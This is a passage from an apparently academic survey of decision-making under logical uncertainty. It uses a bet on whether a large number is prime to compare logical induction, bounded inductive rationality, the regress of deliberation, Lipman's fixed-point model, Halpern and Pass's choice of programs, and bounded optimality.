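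The remaining strategy is to accept that people uncertain about mathematics are incoherent and to measure how incoherent they are by the size of the sure loss relative to the stakes. This helps the agent with credences of 0.7 and 0.7, which can see that it would lose $40 and can reduce the loss without learning more about n. It doesn't help an agent choose a credence in "n is prime" alone. If n is composite, an agent can be made to lose $10 on a $100 ticket with a credence of 0.1 and $50 with a credence of 0.5, so 0.1 is less incoherent. If n is prime, the losses are $90 and $50, so 0.5 is less incoherent. The agent would have to test n to find out which credence is less incoherent.

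### Is the agent free to be lazy?

Hacking used Good's theorem to answer the objection that an agent that need respect only the logic it has worked out is free to work out nothing. The theorem applies to logical facts once they can have credences between 0 and 1, so an agent should reason whenever the expected improvement in its choice outweighs the effort. The same argument was also an answer to Savage on the effort of thinking.

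Pettigrew infers from this that an agent that misses a very simple logical truth is usually at fault, because the reasoning would have taken almost no effort. A logic teacher can be at fault for doubting a law that a first-year student may reasonably doubt, because the teacher can check it with less effort. An agent that could reason without any effort would have to be logically omniscient, so the standard theory is a special case. This defends omniscience as an ideal better than the comparison with frictionless planes does, since it explains why the ideal stops applying when reasoning takes effort.

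The answer depends on the agent having enough credences to do the calculation. Where its credences fit several different weightings of the worlds, Pettigrew counts an option as required only if it is best on all of them. Suppose the agent has a credence of 1/2 that n is prime and knows that the quick check clears every prime, but has no opinion about what share of composites it exposes. Buying the check alone is worth the $2 cost only if it exposes more than 40% of composites, so the agent is not required to prefer it to taking the $60 at once. The agent is required to prefer the full test to taking the $60, because the test has a net value of $4 on every weighting.

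### Where the first credences come from

For the primality bet, this approach gives the planner most of what it needs. It meets the first requirement because it allows a credence of 1/2 after the agent has read the digits. It meets the second if the agent's stock includes sentences about what the tests will print and how those results relate to the box. With the three cases used earlier, the axioms apply in full and the agent can find the $66 plan. It also meets the third requirement, since conditioning gives the new credences when a test ends and the formula for net value subtracts the cost.

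The fourth and fifth requirements are in tension. An agent whose stock contains "7 divides n", "n is composite" and the connection between them will recognize the consequence. If the connection is not in the stock, nothing makes the agent add it. With a larger stock, the agent recognizes more consequences but has to do more work to keep the stock consistent, and the theory has no rule for when to stop adding to it.

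Hacking's axioms also include no rule for choosing a starting probability. Suppose that, instead of coming from a list that was half primes, n had been picked at random from all the 500-digit numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9. About one in 460 of these is prime. An agent that obeys the axioms and knows this will value the box at about 22 cents and the full test at about 9 cents, and will take the $60. An agent that obeys the axioms but doesn't know this might start at 1/2 because it can think of two answers, and pay $16 for the test.

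## Logical induction

An agent that obeys Hacking's axioms can start with a credence of 1/2 where about 1/460 would be right, and the axioms will not correct it. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed using the agent's record on other questions to correct such errors. If an agent has misjudged thousands of mathematical claims in a way that a simple program could have spotted, it should stop making that mistake. Their theory, logical induction, formalizes this idea by treating credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents is a credence of 1/2.

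### A market in sentences

The theory starts with a deductive process, a program that adds proved sentences to a list every day and never removes any. In the standard example, the list on day d contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most d characters. A second program, the market, sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day.

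Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at those prices. A trader must produce its strategy for day d in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in d, such as d² or d¹⁰. It can therefore compute for longer every day, but it cannot carry out a search whose length doubles daily. A trader can profit without determining whether a particular sentence is true. For example, it can buy both "n is prime" and "n is composite" if together they cost less than a dollar.

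A trader's performance is judged by the value of its holdings in every world that is still open. An open world is any assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence proved so far true. Sentences about "every" or "some" number are treated as units with no inner structure. Until enough has been proved about n, some open worlds make n prime and others make it composite, although one of the two is mathematically impossible. Logical induction therefore also uses impossible worlds and removes them by proof, much as in the approach that Halpern and Pucella sketched. But it uses the worlds only to value the traders' holdings. The prices on a given day do not have to be weights on worlds, and they can break the probability axioms.

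A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, taken over every day and every world still possible on that day, is bounded below but not above. The market is a logical inductor if no permitted trader exploits it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a ban on polynomial-time strategies "with finite risk tolerance" that earn unbounded profits.

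The ban still allows traders to make limited profits. A trader that knows n is composite can sell a share in "n is prime" for 50 cents and keep the money. A trader can profit without limit only if the market keeps repeating a mistake.

A trader can also gain from shares that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B, and a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares, which cost $5, are worth at least $10 in every open world, and this counts as a gain under the theory. Hacking's doubt about bets on π that may never pay therefore does not arise here, because the shares have a value in the theory even if no one ever settles them.

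### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces a logical inductor for any deductive process. On day d it does the following:

1. It takes the first d traders from a fixed list of all permitted traders.
2. It scales down each trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than b dollars in any open world. It makes a separate version of the trader for each budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
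3. It adds all these orders together, giving trader number k with budget b a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than $2.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader's orders for the day would gain at most 1/2ᵈ dollars in any world.

Over all days, the combined trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1. If a single trader could gain without limit, the combined trader would too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and loses at most $2 on the rest. Therefore, no single trader can gain without limit.

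The search in the last step always succeeds because the theory requires a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. For a single sentence, a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. If it still buys at $1, it cannot profit, because a share is never worth more than that. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to many sentences at once.

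Unless traders' orders change continuously with the price, some sentences have no stable price. One example is "this sentence's price today is below 50 cents". The sentence is true at any price below 50 cents, so a trader should buy it, and false at any other price, so a trader should sell it. When orders change continuously, the price of such sentences moves towards 50 cents over time, until traders cannot tell which side it is on.

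### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner uncertain about logic. They designed the algorithm to have only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow. Most of the proofs show that if the market lacked the property, some simple trader could exploit it. Below, P_d(A) stands for the price of A on day d.

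The price of every sentence converges to a limit. If the price of A kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high price, making at least 20 cents a round and never holding more than one share.

In the limit, the prices are also coherent. Theorems have a limiting price of 1 and refutable sentences have a limiting price of 0. If the axioms prove that A and B cannot both be true, the limiting price of "A or B" is the sum of the limiting prices of A and B. The limiting prices therefore form an ordinary probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms.

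An agent that waited for proofs could achieve much of this, so the more impressive results concern the market's prices before the proofs arrive. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be a sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can write down, even if their proofs are enormously long. Then P_d(A_d), the price of the d-th theorem on day d, tends to 1. After some point in the sequence, every theorem therefore has a price near 1 by its corresponding day, perhaps centuries before the deductive process reaches it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

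The market's prices also come to reflect relationships between sentences it cannot settle. If the axioms prove that exactly one of A_d, B_d and C_d is true for each day d, then P_d(A_d) + P_d(B_d) + P_d(C_d) tends to 1, even when nobody can yet tell which one is true.

If the traders can find no pattern in a sequence of sentences, the price approaches the frequency of true ones. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if a fraction p of its sentences is true in the long run, and the same fraction is true in every subsequence that a polynomial-time method can pick out, even using the market's prices. For such a sequence, P_d(A_d) tends to p. If the price were below p by some fixed margin infinitely often, a trader could buy each time and gain that margin on average.

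Remote digits of π are the usual example. Let A_d be the claim that a particular digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with d that no trader can compute the digit in time. If no shortcut exists for guessing such digits, the price of A_d tends to 1/10, the credence most people would use in Savage's example.

Logical induction also gives sensible prices to questions that no method can settle. Suppose π contains no run of a thousand 7s, but the axioms cannot prove this. The price of "there is such a run somewhere" stays above 0 for ever, but the price of "a search will find one within f(d) steps" tends to 0 for any computable function f, however fast it grows. An agent using these prices would never become certain that the search would fail, but it would stop expecting the search to succeed within any period it could name.

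### A list of numbers, half of them prime

To apply the theorems to the primality bet, we need an endless version of the list, m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on. Half of the numbers must be prime, and a fast program must be able to write out the list. The price of "m_d is prime" does not tend to 1/2, because mathematicians have known since 2002 how to test any number for primality in polynomial time. A program can therefore test m_d and write down "m_d is prime" or "m_d is composite", whichever is true. The sentences it writes are all theorems, so their prices tend to 1.

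Garrabrant and colleagues note that one can also restrict the market to slower traders, though this loses some of the guarantees. Suppose the traders have time for the quick check but not for the full test, and the numbers that pass look random to them. The price of "m_d is prime" should then approach 0 if m_d fails the quick check and 2/3 if it passes, the same credences the agent reached by conditioning. The price would approach 1/2 only if the traders could not run even the quick check.

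An inductor's prices reflect what its traders can compute. A trader risks money on its shares, but its computing time is free up to a fixed cap. The theory can therefore describe an agent that can do only a limited amount of computation, but not one that must decide whether each calculation is worth the time it takes.

### Putting a price on waiting

The market can still estimate the value of more computation. A program computes the market's later prices, so the market can price sentences about them, such as "on day 1,000, the price of 'n is prime' will be above 0.6". Adding up the prices of sentences like this gives an expected value for any quantity between 0 and 1 that the axioms define.

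Let f(d) be some later day, and write E_d for an expected value calculated on day d. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of sentences that a fast program can write down,

P_d(A_d) − E_d[P_f(d)(A_d)] tends to 0.

Today's price is close to the market's expected value for its later price, as conditioning guarantees for an ordinary Bayesian agent.

For an agent that can take $60 now or wait until day f(d) before choosing, the value of waiting is then

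E_d[max($60, $100 × P_f(d)(A_d))] − max($60, $100 × P_d(A_d)).

If today's price is 1/2 and the market assigns equal probability to its being close to 0 or close to 1 by then, the best choices are worth $80 on average. Waiting is worth $20, the same as the full test. The value of waiting cannot stay negative in the long run, because the better option later is always worth at least $60 and at least as much as the box is worth then. This gives a version of Good's theorem that does not assume logical omniscience.

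The formula assumes that a box which looks worth $90 later will be worth $90 on average, and a further theorem justifies this. If we count only cases where the later price will be above 0.6, the market's present expectation for the box is close to its present expectation of that later price. Garrabrant and colleagues call a close relative of this result self-trust. They have to blur the cut-off at 0.6 slightly because some sentences refer to their own later price. For example, if a sentence states that its price on day f(d) will be below 0.5, the market should treat the sentence as false given that this price will be exactly 0.5.

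### Why the guarantees don't cover one number today

All these results concern what happens as d grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a market is a logical inductor. Their example is setting every price to 0 on day 23. An inductor could also price "n is prime" at 0 throughout the week in which the agent has to choose and still satisfy the criterion.

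No computable rule can determine in general how long an agent must wait before the prices become reliable. Suppose a rule could name, for every theorem and every level short of 1 (0.99, 0.999 and so on), a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the sentence's price falls short of any level after the day named for that level. If the sentence is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price tends to a limit below 1, so the check eventually finds a level that the price falls short of. No method can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic, so the rule cannot exist.

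Even the long-run record can look bad for long periods. Imagine sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where each block is assigned its own remote digit of π, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. If nobody can predict the digits, the prices of new sentences tend to 1/2. But if a block of a billion sentences turns out to be true, an observer will see a billion prices of about 1/2 on sentences that were all true.

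In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) reply that a theory of limited reasoning cannot do better. They say no theory can prescribe the best use of ten hours on a particular computer for every problem, or the right odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). They aim instead for agents that learn to choose well over a long series of decisions. This is a reasonable defence of the theorems, but the agent in the primality bet makes only one choice.

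### Which computation to run

Waiting is also the only way for an agent to learn more from the algorithm. The deductive process proves theorems and the market brings in traders in orders fixed in advance, so an agent that wanted to know about n could not tell the algorithm to work on n first. Choosing what to think about is one of the 17 properties. Garrabrant and colleagues trace it to Savage's 1967 paper and state that their algorithm lacks it.

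They suggest that a separate planner could consult a partly trained inductor when deciding where to spend its computing time, and sometimes decide to train it further. Some of their theorems would help such a planner. The quick check's output for n is a mathematical fact, so the market has a price for it before anyone runs the check. If the planner then runs the check, it can find the price of A given the result B by dividing the price of "A and B" by the price of B. They prove that an inductor conditioned on a sentence in this way every day is a logical inductor for the axioms with that sentence added. On any single day, though, the market may not yet have learned how "and" works in these sentences. It might price "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, which would make the conditional price 1,200%, so the definition caps it at 100%.

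A planner would also need to know what to expect from a test that it ends up not running. When the planner is a program with known inputs, its future actions are logical facts. If it is going to skip the quick check, the price of "the planner runs the quick check" tends to 0, and prices conditional on that sentence become ratios of two tiny numbers. If the price of running the check is 0.002, an error of 0.001 in the price of running it and getting a particular result can move the conditional price from 1/2 to 0 or 1. A trader could earn very little by correcting such an error. The theorem about conditioning doesn't help, because adding a refutable sentence to the axioms makes them inconsistent.

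Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In 1993, a mathematician could have given a sensible answer about elliptic curves if asked what would follow from Fermat's last theorem being false. Once the theorem was proved, any statement could be derived from the assumption that it was false. Garrabrant and colleagues think an inductor's answers to such questions are probably reasonable while the proof is still a long way off, but they have not proved this. The primality bet avoids the problem as long as the agent only needs the price of "n is prime", since whether n is prime does not depend on what the agent does.

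### Learning from the choices one makes

Oesterheld and colleagues do without prices for acts not taken. Their agent faces a series of decisions, and each time it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. It also considers hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
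- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

One of their examples closely resembles the primality bet. The agent can take a sure payment x or an option that pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1, and nothing otherwise. Following a hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises x always yields x, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. If nobody can predict the digits, following a hypothesis that recommends the digit option and promises slightly less than 1/2 yields at least that much on average, so the estimate must also be at least 1/2 in the limit. Since the agent can't overestimate its reward, it must earn the larger of x and 1/2 on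 average, which requires choosing the better option nearly always.

One could apply this to buying computations by treating each plan as an option. In a long series of primality bets, running the quick check and then the full test pays $58, $82 or $42 after costs, and $66 on average. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an option's rewards are random with a given average, the agent learns to earn at least that much. It would therefore learn to earn at least $66 a bet, even without knowing what share of composites the quick check exposes.

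However, the hypotheses, like the traders, are not charged for their computation. If a hypothesis has enough time to test n itself, it can recommend the right option without buying anything, and the agent learns to earn $80. The theory therefore accounts for the cost of a computation only when the computation is offered as an option whose payoff already has that cost subtracted.

Other later work treats logical induction as a starting point. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes improving it as one way to make progress on bounded rationality. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents it as one way to assign something like probabilities to unproved statements, and contrasts it with agents that act only on whether they have found a proof within a fixed budget. Before the budget runs out, such an agent has no measure of how likely a proof is, whereas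 an inductor's price can rise or fall as the search continues.

### Requirements met only in the long run

Logical induction meets the first requirement, since it allows probabilities between 0 and 1 for unsettled logical facts. It also gives a reason to move from 1/2 towards 1/460, which Hacking's axioms do not. An agent that faces a long series of similar questions, and has no time to test the numbers, will learn how often the answer is yes. But the criterion does not determine the probability of a particular sentence on a particular day.

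The market also prices the results of computations not yet run and learns to link them to payoffs, which meets the second requirement. For every number on the endless list, "the full test prints 'prime' if and only if the number is prime" is a theorem, so the prices of its two sides converge over time.

The theory meets half of the third requirement. Prices change as the deductive process proves more sentences, and a planner can condition on a result it has computed itself. But the theory does not model the resources a computation uses, so the planner would have to subtract a penalty for them separately.

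The fourth requirement, respecting obvious consequences, is also guaranteed only in the long run. If the quick check finds that 7 divides n, nothing forces the price of "n is prime" to fall that day, although a market that kept making this mistake would lose money to a very simple trader. The collapse argument does not undermine the theory, because the theory never requires the prices on any given day to respect every easy inference, and the market assigns every theorem a price of 1 only in the limit.

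The theory fails the fifth requirement by a wide margin. To set one day's prices, the algorithm tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every combination of truth values for the sentences being traded. With 100 sentences, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. An agent with a question about a 500-digit number would use less computation by testing the number than by running the full algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can run but which shares its basic idea with many practical methods for combining predictions. They propose trying a small version with a few fast traders, approximate prices and a narrow subject, and leave open whether it would work.

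## The regress of deciding how to decide

An agent that uses logical induction still has to decide how long to run it. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested leaving this to a separate planner, but planning also takes computing time, so something must decide how long to plan. That decision takes time too, which raises the same question again. Any theory that tells an agent to choose the best amount of computing therefore seems to require an endless series of choices. Philosophers and economists call this the regress problem, and it is plausibly the paradox that Savage suspected in any attempt to account for the effort of thinking.

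### The primality bet with an unknown cost

The agent in the primality bet has so far known what its tests cost. Suppose instead that only the full test is available, and that it will cost either $10 or $34, with equal probability, depending on how many steps it needs for this n. The number of steps follows from the digits of n and the program, so the cost is a logical fact too. The test is worth $20 and costs $22 on average, so the agent should take the $60. But it might be able to learn the cost first by spending $1 to read the program's documentation. Half the time it would learn that the test costs $10, run it, and end up with $70 on average. The other half, it would take the $60. This plan is worth $65 − $1 = $64.

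The agent may not know how long the reading will take either. If reading is equally likely to cost $1 or $11, it costs $6 on average, but the information is worth only $5, so the agent should skip the reading unless it can check the documentation's length for 50 cents. If it checks, it will read when reading costs $1 and take the $60 otherwise, which is worth $62 − $0.50 = $61.50 on average.

| What the agent could learn | Value before costs |
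|---|---|
| Whether n is prime | $20 |
| What the full test costs | $5 |
| What reading the documentation costs | $2 |

Learning how much effort a computation takes can never be worth more than the computation would be worth if it took no effort, because the agent uses the information only to decide whether to run it. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, adds that the effort of deciding how to decide rises quickly from one level to the next, while the benefits soon diminish. But the agent would have to calculate to find exactly where the benefits stop being worth the effort.

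Looking one level up can still pay. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, works through an example based on one of Hacking's, in which a scientist has to tell the authorities whether the roads will be icy. The scientist can report at once, run a simulation, or attempt an exact calculation that fails to finish six times in ten. With Icard's costs and payoffs, reporting at once has an expected utility of −2.5, attempting the exact calculation −0.4, and simulating 1.25. The best plan, at 2.35, is to spend an hour finding out whether the exact calculation will finish, and to simulate if it won't. (Icard's figures for the last two are lower because of an arithmetic slip, but the same plan comes out best.)

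Schwarz finds it absurd to think that people choose a process for choosing a process, and so on without end. If the series can stop at one level, it seems it could have stopped at the level before. Someone at a fork in the road can apparently take either path, or sit down and calculate, without first choosing a method of choosing. This fairly describes how people behave, but the regress is still a problem for the claim that an agent is justified in stopping where it does because stopping there is the best choice.

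### Lipman's fixed point

Theories like Russell and Wefald's seem inconsistent, because they assume that an agent too limited to find the best action can nevertheless find the best way of thinking about it. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, answers this charge by building a model that includes every level. His example is like his later one about a digit of √2, except that the uncertain payment might depend on whether a given 500-digit number is prime. The construction works like this:

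1. The model starts with the actions, such as taking the $60 or the box, and with a set of states that describe what the agent is unsure of about them. Some of these states are logically impossible, as in Hintikka's proposal.
2. It then adds procedures. A procedure begins with an action or a computation, and specifies what to do after each possible result of the computation. Taking the $60 without thinking counts as a procedure.
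3. The agent may be unsure about the procedures, for example about what the full test costs, so the model adds states to describe this.
4. The new uncertainty makes new computations possible, such as finding out what the full test costs. These allow more procedures, which bring more uncertainty, and so on.

Adding options must not change how the agent sees the old ones. Lipman looks for a fixed point, a stage at which the model already includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty and describes the agent's uncertainty about every procedure. The modeller carries out this construction, so the agent does not have to think through the stages.

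Collecting all the procedures from stages 1, 2, 3 and so on may not produce a fixed point, because the collection can be incomplete. For example, a procedure could test n, then investigate how much computation such tests take, then investigate how much computation those investigations take, and so on through every stage. This procedure does not belong to any numbered stage, because it always uses some computations that first appear in a later one. Yet once all the stages are in the model, the agent could follow it. Lipman allows procedures that never stop, partly because no algorithm can determine in general which procedures stop.

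Limiting the number of steps does not always help. If a computation has infinitely many possible results, such as all English sentences, a two-step procedure can follow the first result with a computation from stage 1, the second with one from stage 2, and so on. The numbered stages are enough if every procedure has a limit on its steps and every computation has finitely many possible results and draws on a limited number of stages. The agent in the primality bet plausibly meets these conditions, since its tests print one of two words and it cannot pay for them forever. Lipman prefers not to rely on these conditions, because in many problems there seems to be time for one more computation.

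The theorem needs some limit on what a single computation can reveal. Suppose every yes-or-no question about the states counted as a computation. With three states there are eight such questions, because each state can get either answer. There are always more questions than states, even if there are infinitely many states. The procedures would then outnumber the states that are supposed to describe the agent's uncertainty about them, and no stage could be final. Lipman therefore limits how many stages of uncertainty one computation can draw on. The limit can be a very large infinite number, so it rules out little.

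The construction then continues past the numbered stages. The collection of all of them becomes a new stage, ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and then by stages beyond all of those. This transfinite sequence eventually reaches a stage where, for any procedure the agent could follow, some earlier stage comes after all the stages whose computations the procedure uses. Every procedure then already belongs to an earlier stage, so nothing new appears. For example, suppose the results of computations are English sentences, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each computation draws on no more stages than can be numbered in this way. The construction is then complete by the first stage that has too many stages before it to number.

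Lipman's theorem shows that we can consistently describe a limited agent as choosing the option it perceives as best, even when its options include every way of improving its perceptions. But the proof doesn't show how to find the final set of options, or how an agent could evaluate them. It also doesn't guarantee that a best option exists, since every option in an infinite set may have a better one. Some uncertainty always remains, because no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure.

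The model also takes the agent's perceptions as given. Lipman calls how they form "an important and difficult problem" and points out that they may depend on how the options are presented. An agent with a list of 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the second is always better than the first, but may not if the better one is in row 20,000.

Thorstad objects that transfinite stages have little to do with the problems limited agents face. Lipman can reply that the stages are only a device for building the model. But the agent in the finished model still has an opinion about every procedure in it, which is far more than a real planner could store. Like Lipman's 1999 theorem, the result is more useful for describing an agent from outside than for guiding one. Thorstad also cites the economist Philippe Mongin's 2000 finding that a solution exists only if the agent's deliberation leads to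 the same action in every state. Such an agent would make the same choice whatever the full test printed.

### Choosing a program

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, combine computing and acting in one choice. Their agent chooses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer program, and the machine selects the action. The agent's utility depends on the action and on the machine's complexity, which can stand for its running time, its use of memory, or how hard it is to think of. If the state is s and the input is t, machine M produces the output O(M, s, t) with complexity C(M, s, t). Its expected utility is

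Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where the sum covers all states and inputs. Mathematics fixes what a machine prints and how long it runs, but here both can vary with the state, because the agent may be wrong about them. The states are therefore impossible worlds with probabilities.

A program can include its own planning, so each level of the regress becomes part of a program. In the primality bet with an uncertain cost, one program takes the $60. Another runs the full test whatever it costs, which is worth $80 − $22 = $58. A third reads the documentation for $1 and runs the test only if it costs $10, which is worth $64. The agent can compare all three in a single step.

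Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) point out in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* that if the agent chooses a machine after seeing n, the best machine does no calculation. One machine says "prime" and stops, and another says "composite" and stops. Both are instant, and one of them is correct. The agent does not know which, and the impossible states represent its ignorance. With a credence of 1/2 that n is prime, it values a machine that takes the box immediately at only $50.

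Halpern and Pass also define the value of computational information, which measures how much an agent gains from information that helps it compute. Suppose the information would tell the agent which of several groups of states, q, contains the actual one. Its value is

Σ Pr(q) × sup EU(M | q) − sup EU(M),

where the sum covers the groups, and "sup" means the highest expected utility that the available machines reach or approach. This has the same form as the value of a computation, with machines in place of actions. Learning the cost of the full test, for example, is worth 1/2 × $70 + 1/2 × $60 − $60 = $5, as before.

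Their main example is a safe that contains a secret number worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The combination has 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Someone offers to reveal the first 20 digits. Without them, the agent has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of opening the safe, so trying is worth about 95 cents. With them, it is sure to succeed, so the digits are worth almost the full $1,000,000. A calculation that ignores computing gives them no value, because they do not change the probability of any secret number.

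The value can also depend heavily on the agent's starting credences. In another example, correctly saying whether a number is prime is worth 10 and passing is worth 1. If primes and composites are equally likely, learning a fast and reliable test is worth close to 9. If the number is chosen at random from those below 2⁴⁰, the test is worth very little, because most of these numbers are composite and a machine that always answers "composite" does nearly as well.

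These calculations require probabilities for what each machine will print and how long it will take, and Halpern and Pass acknowledge that working them out takes computation too. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass 2014), which presents a related theory of games, assumes that players know how much computation every machine needs, and it does not count the computation needed to find the best machine. Halpern and Pass consider this reasonable for players with enough experience of the machines, but it is much less reasonable for an agent facing an unfamiliar test. If the computation used to choose a machine does count, the agent needs some way of deciding how carefully to choose, and the regress returns.

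Halpern and Pass suggest two extensions. In the first, the machines would compute probabilities and utilities as well as actions, and the agent would start with a range of probabilities and narrow it. In the second, the agent could give up some utility to consider more machines. They note that the first extension would require a new account of optimal choice. Schwarz doubts that their approach addresses the central problem, because it relies on intermediate credences over impossible worlds, which he thinks need closer examination.

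### Agents with a few states

Another approach is to limit what an agent can compute instead of penalizing it for computing. Halpern and colleagues review work that models the agent as a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them as signals arrive. The economist Andrea Wilson studied an automaton that must eventually decide whether the world is good or bad. The best automaton of a given size responds only to the strongest signal for each answer. Its states form a line from "good" to "bad", and it rarely leaves either end after reaching it.

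Two such automata can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose each has five states, numbered 0 ("good") to 4 ("bad"), with one starting in state 1 and the other in state 2. Early evidence that the world is good moves them to states 0 and 1. Later evidence that the world is bad leaves the first in state 0 but moves the second to state 4.

An automaton can do well with very few states. In simulations by Halpern and colleagues, a risky action had a payoff of 1 when the world was good and −1 when it was bad, and a safe action had a payoff of 0. The world changed with a probability of 0.001 in each round, and the agent received one of four signals, but only when it took the risky action. An agent that always knew whether the world was good or bad would average 0.5 a round, and one that always took the risky action would average 0. An automaton with five states averaged more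 than 0.4, and one with two states averaged more than 0.15.

These automata never decide whether to compute longer, because their rules already determine how they respond to each signal. The theorist chose those rules, and the computation used to choose them isn't counted as the automaton's.

### Rules for stopping

An agent could try to end the regress by stopping once it has a satisfactory option. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed in 1983 that at some level the agent should decide to stop deliberating and act. Thorstad replies that the regress is a problem because we need a reason to stop at one level instead of another. An agent that acts without further thought has no guarantee of a satisfactory result. It also has to choose what counts as satisfactory, and people often deliberate about that.

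Thorstad's own solution is to judge each level separately, so that nobody has to solve them all together. How to act, how to deliberate and how to choose a way of deliberating are different problems, and an agent faces only those in which it has real options. The best response to a high-level problem may be to do nothing. Twelfth-order deliberation, for example, would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worth starting. This explains why an agent can be justified in not asking a further question, but not how to recognize when it is.

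In practice, an agent can use a simple rule without re-examining it each time. For the randomized primality test, a fixed rule of running up to three rounds is worth only 75 cents less than the best plan, which runs up to four. If working out the best number of rounds costs more than 75 cents, the agent does better with the fixed rule. But the rule would be bad for a bet with prizes a hundred times smaller, where the agent would spend $4.75 on average to improve a payoff of 60 cents.

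Icard treats thinking as drawing samples from one's own model of the world, with more samples giving a better estimate of which action is best. In simulations, an agent that set the number of samples by a simple step function of the problem's importance and the resources needed for sampling did better than any agent that always drew the same number. Because the function only approximates the best amount of thinking, it takes little enough computation to be practical.

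An agent can also learn when to stop. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent could learn this over many bets, but it would still have to decide how much to experiment with different plans. People may rely on feelings they have learned to associate with good or bad reasoning. Thorstad discusses the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Yet they take longer and feel less confident than with a version that does not invite the mistake, which suggests that they notice a risk of error.

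Thorstad argues that such mistakes do not show that people are bad at deciding when to calculate. A rule that excluded every misleading shortcut would require a full calculation every time. A sensible rule allows some errors to save effort, so we have to judge it by its results over many problems.

### The best program for the hardware

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed judging whole programs in this way. They were dissatisfied with two other standards. One requires only that an agent eventually find the right action, so a chess program could meet it while taking 10⁵⁰ times too long. The other requires the best combination of computations and action in each decision, but finding that combination itself takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

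Their alternative is bounded optimality. Suppose a designer has a machine M, a set of environments **E** with a probability for each, and a utility function for what happens in them. If V(l, M, **E**) is the average utility of running program l on M in those environments, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**),

where l ranges over the programs that M can run. Some program always meets this standard, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, and at least one of them has the best average results at tournament chess. The program does not need to know that it is the best, or even to represent the designer's utility function.

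Russell and Subramanian find the best programs for some simple cases, in which the designer has a set of decision procedures and knows how long each takes and how good its decisions are. With a fixed deadline, the best program runs only the best procedure that finishes in time. If the value of a decision falls by the same amount each second, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the value lost while it runs.

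An unpredictable deadline makes the choice harder. A mail-sorting machine, for example, must read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. One procedure takes five seconds and makes a decision worth 0.5, and another takes seven seconds and makes a decision worth 0.7. Run on its own, the faster procedure finishes in time with probability 0.5, so its expected value is 0.25. The slower one finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 0.21.

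Bounded optimality only moves the regress from the agent to the designer, who must search through the programs and also has limited time. Still, moving the work can make it worthwhile. Suppose it costs a designer $1,000 to discover that an agent in the original primality bet should run the quick check before the full test. This plan earns $2 more per bet than going straight to the full test, so the work pays for itself after 500 bets. An agent that repeated the planning for every bet would lose nearly $1,000 each time. The designer can also work before any deadline applies, and can settle for a program that is merely better than the alternatives.

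The reply works only if the agent faces many bets. Russell and Subramanian note that for a single decision in a single situation, bounded optimality coincides with the standard of choosing the best computations in each decision. If the agent will only ever face one known number n, the best program takes the right option instantly, and the designer has to find out whether n is prime to identify that program.

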